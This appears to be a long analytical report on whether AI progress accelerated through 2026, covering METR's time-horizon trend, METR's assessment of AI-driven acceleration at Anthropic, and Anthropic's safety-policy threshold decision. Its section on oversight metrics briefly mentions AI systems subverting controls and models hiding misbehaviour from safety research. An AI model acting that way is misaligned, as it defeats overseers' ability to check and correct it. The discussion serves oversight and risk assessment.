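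In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that Mythos had exhausted the suite only at the 50% success level, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He was partly right. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate. The 80% horizons could therefore have shown the trend for about two more doublings, or seven to nine months at 3.6 months per doubling. Much higher success rates are harder to use, because a few faulty tasks can distort the result.

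### Epoch AI's comparison of four measures

Other measures can help check whether METR's tasks were responsible for the faster trend. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested METR's horizons alongside its own general capability index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2.

The best description of the three measures that had sped up combined the two rival explanations, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted each measure almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate.

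WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If Epoch AI is right, the acceleration was real but narrower than the other measures suggest, because those mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. WeirdML V2 could also have missed a change because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

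The faster pace could still have been temporary. Companies can expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it uses a small share of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. If this argument is right, progress should eventually slow, but METR's public measurements had not shown a slowdown by November. As Mowshowitz argued, evidence from unreleased models also counted against a one-time jump.

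### Errors in the human times

Some critics doubt the human completion times used to calculate time horizons. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. These are good reasons to distrust a claim that a model has a 12-hour horizon, but weaker reasons to distrust the trend. If everyone METR timed were twice as slow as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

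In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (November 2026) repeated METR's calculation while allowing for errors in the human completion times, including the estimated ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. If it had, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

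### Whether capability has equal units

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody can say whether AI progress is speeding up without a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. No such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks measure something related to capability, but a small increase in score may reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse.

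The same data can show steady, accelerating or slowing progress, depending on how progress is measured. Suppose three models come out a year apart, with horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours. The horizon doubles twice a year, which is a steady rate, but the yearly gain in hours rises from 3 to 12. And if a model that can handle four-hour tasks needs little extra skill for 16-hour ones, progress in capability has slowed.

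Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, which makes the units on METR's scale unequal. It is much easier for a model to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In 2024 the best horizons rose from less than ten minutes with GPT-4o to 39 minutes with o1, so part of that increase may have been easier than it looked. This weakens the earliest hint of acceleration, but it cannot explain the later growth from one hour to 12 hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

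Lewis's argument is strong against broad statements such as "AI is progressing twice as fast". It matters less for warning, where a developer may only need to know when models will be able to do a particular dangerous task. If models keep passing milestones earlier than the old trend predicted, the next one will probably come early too, whatever units are used to measure progress. The argument matters again when someone extends the trend line beyond the longest tasks in the suite, because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the relationship between a task's length and its difficulty may be different there.

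### METR's report of November 2026

METR published its next measurements on 20 November, using new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, close to the 104 days estimated 20 months earlier from a handful of 2024 models. The match was partly luck, because in the months between, METR's estimates for recent models had ranged from 89 to 143 days.

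The report also covered work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the 3.6-month figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers.

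Horizons on real work were much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. His case is strong for current ability, since a horizon of a few hours is far below 27 hours, but weaker for growth. In October the agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. By that comparison, the horizon on real work more than doubled in seven months, faster than METR's original trend. Naam's own comparison, which used an 80% success rate from June to October, found much slower growth than the forecasts predicted.

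### How early someone could have called the change

By the end of April 2025, an observer had the fast but uncertain 2024 trend and the surprisingly high result for o3. This was enough evidence to start planning for a doubling time of three or four months as well as seven, but not to conclude that the pace had changed for good. In January 2026 METR's interval excluded the old pace, though partly because of the new tasks. Epoch AI's test in April added other measures and could have found no change, as it did for WeirdML V2. A careful observer could probably have identified the change in January and been fairly confident by April. A running test such as CUSUM might have detected it sooner, and Kwa and colleagues had recommended formally testing whether the trend changed in 2024.

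Confirming the change therefore took about ten to thirteen months from the first hint. The table shows how much warning time that delay would have used if the danger began at a horizon of 64 hours and the doubling time was 3.6 months.

| Date and evidence | Best measured horizon | Time left before 64 hours |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, first hint | 1 hour | 22 months |
| January 2026, revised tasks | 5 hours | 13 months |
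| April 2026, Epoch AI's test | 12 hours | 9 months |
| November 2026, METR's report | 27 hours | 4½ months |

A developer that needed six months to respond would have been ready in time if it had started in April 2026, but about six weeks late if it had waited for METR's November report. Someone relying on the seven-month trend in March 2025 would have expected to have three and a half years.

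## METR's measurement of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

Time horizons can show that models are improving faster, but not whether AI is the cause. Finding that out requires examining a developer's own records, which METR did at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It offered those two numbers only as a rough guide to its uncertainty, though some press accounts treat them as the limits of a confidence interval.

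### What METR could see

METR's team was the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, in interviews that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for its internal models, past improvements in training efficiency, training compute, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much each team thought AI was helping. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met METR often and did some of the analysis. This probably saved METR a lot of time, but it also made METR partly reliant on the company's own understanding of its data.

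Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. In a few cases, Anthropic refused a request because it considered the information too sensitive. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

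According to The Indian Express, the most useful data included the scores of three unreleased models: Model 2, whose training ended in July, Model 3 (August–September) and Model 4 (September–October). Anthropic had already estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

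### How AECI turns many tests into one score

METR's main published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a single capability score, even though different models have taken different tests. It relies on item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

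s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Suppose a is 0.1 for two benchmarks, X and Y. Model A scores 50% on X, so its capability equals X's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on X, which puts its capability 10 points above A's, but only 27% on Y, so Y's difficulty is 10 points above B's capability. Model C scores 50% on Y, so its capability is 20 points above A's, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

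In this example, the comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If Anthropic had tuned B to tasks like those in X, B would look more capable than it was, Y would look harder than it was, and the index would overstate C's lead. Using more benchmarks makes such errors less likely. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic's version (AECI) uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and too few models have scores on both internal and public benchmarks to compare AECI scores directly with the public index.

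### Estimating the change of slope

To measure acceleration, analysts plot the scores against time, fit one straight line before a break and another after it, and divide the second slope by the first. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and put the newer trend at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the older trend, Anthropic's models previously gained about 15 points a year.

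| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate for Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| Other choices of method, benchmarks and models | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 |

Other analysis choices give a wider range than the 95% interval because the interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. The low values may be unusual, though, since almost every variation METR tried still gave a figure of about 2, according to Rodriguez.

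The measured acceleration is the new pace of progress divided by the old one, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20 points a year rather than 15, the new pace of 29 points a year would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.45.

A fit with a single break also assumes that the pace changed once and then stayed constant. If the pace is still rising, the second line averages in the slower months just after the break and understates the current pace. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again. In its April test, Epoch AI added a break only if the better fit justified the extra complexity, which is a useful precaution because anyone who looks for a break in a short, noisy series will usually find one.

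AECI could overstate or understate progress on work outside its tests. It covers mostly tasks with checkable answers, which developers may have tuned their models to do. But Rodriguez notes METR's point that mathematics scores had not started rising much faster even while AI was solving Millennium Prize Problems. If tests can miss that much improvement, the index may not always reflect faster progress.

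### Acceleration or catching up

When other developers' models are included, the estimate is 1.4, which suggests that the industry's frontier sped up less than Anthropic did. METR thought this might be because Anthropic was catching up or had tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals had.

The blogger nostalgebraist developed the catching-up explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) shortly after METR published. On the public index, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then held steady. Anthropic's pace showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. If coding agents had sped up the industry again in 2025, one might expect the leading edge to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. Anthropic may therefore have gained the benefits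 of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

This is a serious objection to the view that AI assistance caused the change. Rodriguez writes that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and agents in 2024 were probably too weak to be the reason. METR had internal data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning that might resolve the objection, but outsiders cannot see them.

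Toby Ord's objection about Mythos's bigger training run also gives a figure of 1.4, but he gets it by reinterpreting Anthropic's own scores, without adding anyone else's. dprkay tried a similar explanation on the graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times the earlier one. New data would not settle the matter quickly. If the old slope was 15 points a year, the two explanations predict 24 and 29 points a year from now on, a difference of only about 2 points after six months. That is close to the gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points that dprkay found between models that appear to be different versions of the same one.

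In reply to Ord, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. A check of this kind can confirm that Anthropic sped up but cannot show the cause.

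### Ruling out training compute

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but this alone would not increase the rate of improvement. If a company triples its training compute every year and each tripling adds 15 points, its models will improve by 15 points a year indefinitely. To reach 29 points a year from compute alone, it would have to multiply its compute by about eight every year. METR had the compute figures and saw no such change in them.

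This is probably the firmest of METR's findings about causes, since compute is easy to count, but it rules out only one alternative, faster growth in compute. A new training method or better data could steepen the trend even if compute kept growing at the same rate. METR also did not exclude every effect of scale, such as a single unusually large model arriving just after the break, which is the possibility Ord's objection depends on.

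### The estimate that AI caused 80%

METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. EconoTimes reported that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. The result would be 1.24 times if the pace has risen by a factor of only 1.3, and 2.6 times if it has tripled. These figures don't account for METR's uncertainty about the 80% share.

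The timing offers some support, since the break in October 2025 came at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also described changes in their work. One told METR that colleagues could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which worked.

But the timing may fit too closely, because better coding tools take time to produce better research, and that research takes time to reach a finished model. If this takes six months, the agents of October 2025 would have started to affect test scores only in spring 2026. METR's account allows for this delay. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. If so, either AI's contribution grew at about the time the other causes weakened, or the pace kept rising. METR found a sign that some growth rates had recently increased, which fits the second possibility.

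AI still helped mainly as an assistant, although researchers in several parts of the training process reported early signs of autonomous research. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning behind the 80% figure.

### Staff polls

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports this figure as an average, while EconoTimes reports it as the highest estimate. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little thought into their answers, and because a more productive employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

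A calculation shows how large that second gap can be. Suppose AI makes coding 12 times as fast and coding used to take half of a researcher's time. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the time it took before, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. If coding used to take 30% of the time, the researcher would get about 1.4 times as much done, and if it took 80%, about 3.8 times. The same poll result therefore fits almost any figure in METR's range. Progress may rise even less than output if researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

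METR's treatment of the October polls is consistent with its earlier criticism of an Anthropic staff survey whose results supported the opposite conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used that survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and criticised the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer choices. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

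People outside Anthropic make more modest claims. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR thought even these answers might be too high.

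Controlled trials would be better than a poll, but they have become hard to run. METR's first trial, using data from early 2025, found that experienced developers took about 20% longer with AI. It started another in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why the results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed people who benefited most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Developers who ran several agents at once could not reliably say how long each task had taken.

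### No bottleneck in sight

METR looked for anything that might stop progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of compute for training or experiments, a lack of data, or slower algorithmic improvement. It found no sign of a significant limit. This finding was important because METR had previously thought that a large acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the need for ever more compute.

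This finding is also one of the least certain. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times in 11 weeks as it received more detailed information. METR was not confident in its final view, which might have changed again with more time. Mowshowitz found the conclusion unsurprising but regretted that Anthropic had removed the analysis behind it. As a warning, the finding mainly means that developers should not count on progress slowing down by itself while they prepare their safeguards.

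### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether important findings depended on it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the removed points are hard to describe without revealing them.

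Outsiders can use public models to check that Anthropic's progress became faster, but they have to trust METR on the growth of training compute, AI's share of the acceleration and the lack of bottlenecks. METR accepted that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also warned that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff disagreed about how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different answer if they had seen all the evidence.

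METR's change of mind gives outsiders some indirect evidence. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, yet most of those who worked on the assessment ended up estimating it at about 2. Rodriguez reports that the missing evidence made METR take the finding more seriously. If sceptics moved that far after seeing private data, the data were probably fairly strong.

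Anthropic's worry about helping other developers is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could spread the acceleration that worries METR. Sam McCandlish also cited commercial sensitivity in the statement that ETV Bharat printed. Both concerns are reasons not to publish the evidence, but they don't justify withholding it from people who would keep it secret.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic declined on 4 December for the reasons it had given METR. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He accepted the case for keeping commercial secrets out of print, but asked to see the report in confidence by 11 December. Sharing it with the committee would carry some risk of a leak, and members might need expert help to judge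 the data, but it would let someone other than METR check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

### The indicators METR had and those it lacked

Eight months before METR's assessment, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is automating AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. It argued that no single metric is reliable, but that several together can offset each other's weaknesses. The table compares 11 of the metrics with METR's published summary of the data it received. The summary leaves out some details, so METR may have seen more than the table shows.

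| Proposed metric | Data METR reported receiving |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI's research ability | Internal benchmark scores, including unreleased models |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | None |
| Staff surveys | Yes, by team |
| Number of researchers | Yes |
| How computing power is distributed | Partly: training compute in many areas |
| Capital's share of research spending | Partly: spending on running AI agents |
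| How researchers divide their time | None |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | None |
| Later checks of how well oversight worked | None |
| Incidents of AI subverting controls | None |
| Lists of what AI systems may do without asking | None |

The last five are the metrics Chan and colleagues recommend that companies use to track oversight. METR set out to measure the pace of progress and its causes, so it had less reason to ask for them. But the danger of a given pace depends partly on whether people can still check the work. If AI produces twice as many experiments and staff can review only as many as before, half go unreviewed. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated research. METR's assessment cannot confirm either trend.

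The surveys by team could have answered another of their questions, whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide misbehaviour. If a company's capabilities research became twice as fast and its safety research only 1.5 times as fast, its safeguards would fall behind even if both teams reported large benefits.

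Chan and colleagues expected that companies would not want to publish some of these figures. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for four of them: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents of AI subverting controls, the distribution of computing power, and capital's share of research spending. Governments could then publish industry totals, which would reveal less about any one company. Outside researchers can already estimate headcount and the distribution of computing power from public sources. They could use these estimates to roughly test METR's finding about compute, but not its estimate of how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

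## Anthropic's decision that its acceleration threshold had been met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that the pace at which it was improving its models met the threshold in its own safety policy. METR, which had published its assessment five days earlier, could estimate that pace, but only Anthropic could decide whether it met the threshold. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected of future models.

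### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons, energy and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research. A model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, would meet the threshold. So would "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

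- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. It compares this with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

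Anthropic considers progress to have doubled when one year brings as much as two normally would. In its example, compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years at that rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A company that achieved this in one year would have doubled its pace, though doubling its researchers' productivity might not be enough to do so.

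This test is stricter than METR's because it uses the fastest earlier pace as its baseline, while METR's baseline may have been a slow period for Anthropic. METR's estimate of 1.9 is therefore not a direct measure of how close the company was to the threshold.

When it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, record and analyse all critical AI development, and test Claude systematically for dangerous tendencies. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. The plans do not include a pause or waiting period. Anthropic's risk reports are to describe progress on all these measures, and at least one outside expert is to review the reports.

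The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For example, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally.

### Forethought's earlier proposal

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a research note published in March 2025, proposed a similar threshold with much stronger consequences. Its danger level is AI that makes software progress (improvements that do not come from extra computing power) three times as fast as in 2020–23. For example, if the compute needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would then halve every four months.

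A company that waited for that level would have little time to respond, so Forethought added two early warning signs. One is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The long period guards against a lucky streak but delays the warning. If the pace of software progress had doubled in October 2025, the sign would not have appeared until April 2027. Forethought therefore allows a shorter test, one year's worth of progress in six months, when AI is very likely to be the cause.

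The other sign is meant for a sudden jump, when research could go from double to triple speed in almost no time. Companies would test whether a model can do a set of AI research tasks by itself. A model that failed, say, five out of ten would be unlikely to speed up research much. A company that saw either sign should pause development unless it already had strong protections, including security that could withstand a well-resourced state.

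Anthropic's threshold is double the normal pace of overall progress, while Forethought's danger level is triple the normal pace of software progress alone. If compute in Anthropic's example keeps growing threefold a year, software would have to improve 27-fold to reach an 81-fold total gain. That is three years' normal software improvement in one year, so Anthropic's threshold would coincide with Forethought's danger level. If the pace of software progress only doubled, the total gain would be 27-fold, or 1.5 times the normal overall pace.

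By this calculation, an overall acceleration of 1.5 would already be a warning sign for Forethought, though the exact figure could differ because the even split between compute and algorithms is only an illustration. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated at least that much acceleration in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the November decision. But Anthropic had no formal threshold at which to start preparing, although it acknowledged in the policy that adding earlier thresholds with milder measures might be sensible.

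### The February and August risk reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic used an earlier threshold called AI R&D-4. On 10 February, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but noted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. In its first risk report under the new policy, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

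Besides criticizing the staff survey behind that argument, METR objected in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. This was probably the more important criticism, because a company that looks only for full automation would not notice if AI tripled the pace of research while people still did part of the work.

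METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which change before the final results do.

By August, Anthropic was using such indicators. Its next risk report covered the period up to 15 July, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported its publication on 14 August. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was only just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might exceed 2.

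METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that pace, two years of progress would take one year and about six days. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right, since nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. KSL reported that METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

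The cause of the acceleration was uncertain too. Zinner notes that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but thought its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then. The policy requires only that AI plausibly played a substantial role, so by August the decision depended mostly on whether the acceleration was slightly below or slightly above 2.

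### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

| Date | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 26 October | In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | In an amended prospectus, it says that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it has missed an acceleration in the past |
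| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, Anthropic says the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | In a second amendment, Anthropic says it has determined that it has met the threshold |

Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

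METR's findings probably did not surprise Anthropic on 5 November, because METR had already sent the company its full report for redaction. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, the threshold already looked crossed. Five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed the same conclusion, but it relied on forecasts, whereas Cotra was judging acceleration that METR had measured.

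Outsiders cannot check those forecasts. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR had seen some forecasts for a future model but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner also found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so people who did not read share prospectuses could easily have missed the decision.

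### Why the system card and the determination can both be true

Anthropic said on consecutive days that its newest released model had not met the acceleration threshold and that the company itself had. Zinner points out that the system card assesses one model, while the company's determination concerns where its research is heading. The policy allows for this difference because the company can meet the threshold either by observing a doubling or by expecting one.

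Suppose capability normally rises 15 points a year, so a doubled rate would be 30. If the newest models are 28 points above those of a year earlier, the observed acceleration is about 1.9 times the normal rate, and no current model has met the threshold. If tests of unfinished models also suggest a gain of 33 points over the next year, the expected acceleration is 2.2 times the normal rate, and the company has met the threshold. Anthropic has not published such figures, but its two statements would be consistent with them.

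In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objected strongly to the system card, arguing that after METR's report, Anthropic could not confidently say that using Mythos 5.2 internally left the company below the threshold. METR's estimate included the unreleased Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the slightly older Model 3. The version of Model 3 that METR had data on was also better at AI research than the released version. The system card could therefore still be right, but Mowshowitz considers Mythos 5.2 and Model 4 reasonably close in ability.

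He is right that the evidence did not justify confidence. But Anthropic called its assessment uncertain, so the disagreement is partly about which answer to give when the evidence is close to the threshold. The two documents were consistent, but the system card alone gave a misleading impression of how close the company was to the threshold.

### Where the 118 days went

METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic disclosed its determination 118 days after that date. How much of that time went to detecting the acceleration, and how much to deciding that it met the threshold, depends on when Anthropic first had a usable signal. That signal could have come as early as the private August report, in which the company already considered an acceleration above 2 plausible, or as late as the prospectus of 2 November, in which it expected to meet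 the threshold soon.

| Stage | Signal in August | Signal in November |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 days, to 14 August | 110 days, to 2 November |
| Decision | 88 days, to 10 November | 8 days, to 10 November |
| Activation | Mostly after day 118 | Mostly after day 118 |

August seems the better starting point, because an estimate just below the threshold, with a plausible chance of being above it, was enough to start deciding. If so, Anthropic spent about three-quarters of the time gathering more evidence and reaching a decision. METR's 11-week investigation fell almost entirely within this period. The dates are approximate, because Anthropic may have finished its August analysis before publishing it and made its determination a few days before disclosing it.

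As Rodriguez describes the policy, Anthropic planned to have the security and monitoring measures in place by the time it reached the threshold, so activating them should have taken little time. On 10 November, however, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. It announced its main response on 30 November, day 138, and some of that response would not be complete until at least January.

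Whether 118 days was too slow depends on when the acceleration reached 2. If that happened by July, Anthropic recognised it nearly four months late, and at METR's latest doubling time, time horizons would have slightly more than doubled in the meantime. But most of the researchers involved thought the models had not crossed the threshold by then. If the acceleration would reach 2 only with future models, Anthropic made its decision beforehand, as an early warning is supposed to allow.

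### What Anthropic did by 30 November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the response in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposed new laws. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said that no safety incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay.

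Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number shows how much work remained before the company could consider itself secure against a well-resourced attacker, although Amodei thought it was typical of what AI was finding across the industry.

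The company also paused general releases of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The release pause protects the public from misuse but does little about acceleration, which the wait targets more directly by delaying each model's use in building the next.

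A rough calculation suggests that the two-week wait slows development modestly. If Anthropic finished a new model every six weeks and could not start on the next until it had the new one's help, the wait would make each cycle a third longer. In practice, researchers can keep working with the previous model, so the slowdown would be smaller. Two weeks is enough time for many automated tests and for people to examine suspicious results, but much too short for a study like the eight-week laboratory trial of 2025.

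The pretraining delay is larger. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks. Amodei pointed out that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that China's are generally 6 to 12 months behind. Six weeks would use up between 12% and 23% of the American lead if Chinese developers kept their current pace. Amodei thinks a complete halt would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks companies now need to slow down enough to make development safe.

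### Which steps the policy required

Most of the costly steps went beyond the policy.

| Step | Status under the policy |
|---|---|
| Delaying pretraining | Not required |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model for research | Not required |
| Pausing general releases | Not required |
| Moving more than 100 staff to safety work | No number set, but the planned work needs staff |
| Restricted computing clusters | Not specified, but they support the planned security research |
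| Recording and analysing critical AI development | Planned |
| Risk reports with outside review | Planned, with some binding rules |

Even the planned measures bind Anthropic fairly loosely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at this threshold the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. Anthropic describes these goals as ambitious but achievable, and says explicitly that they are not hard commitments. It promises to grade its own progress in public, so missing a goal would mainly embarrass the company.

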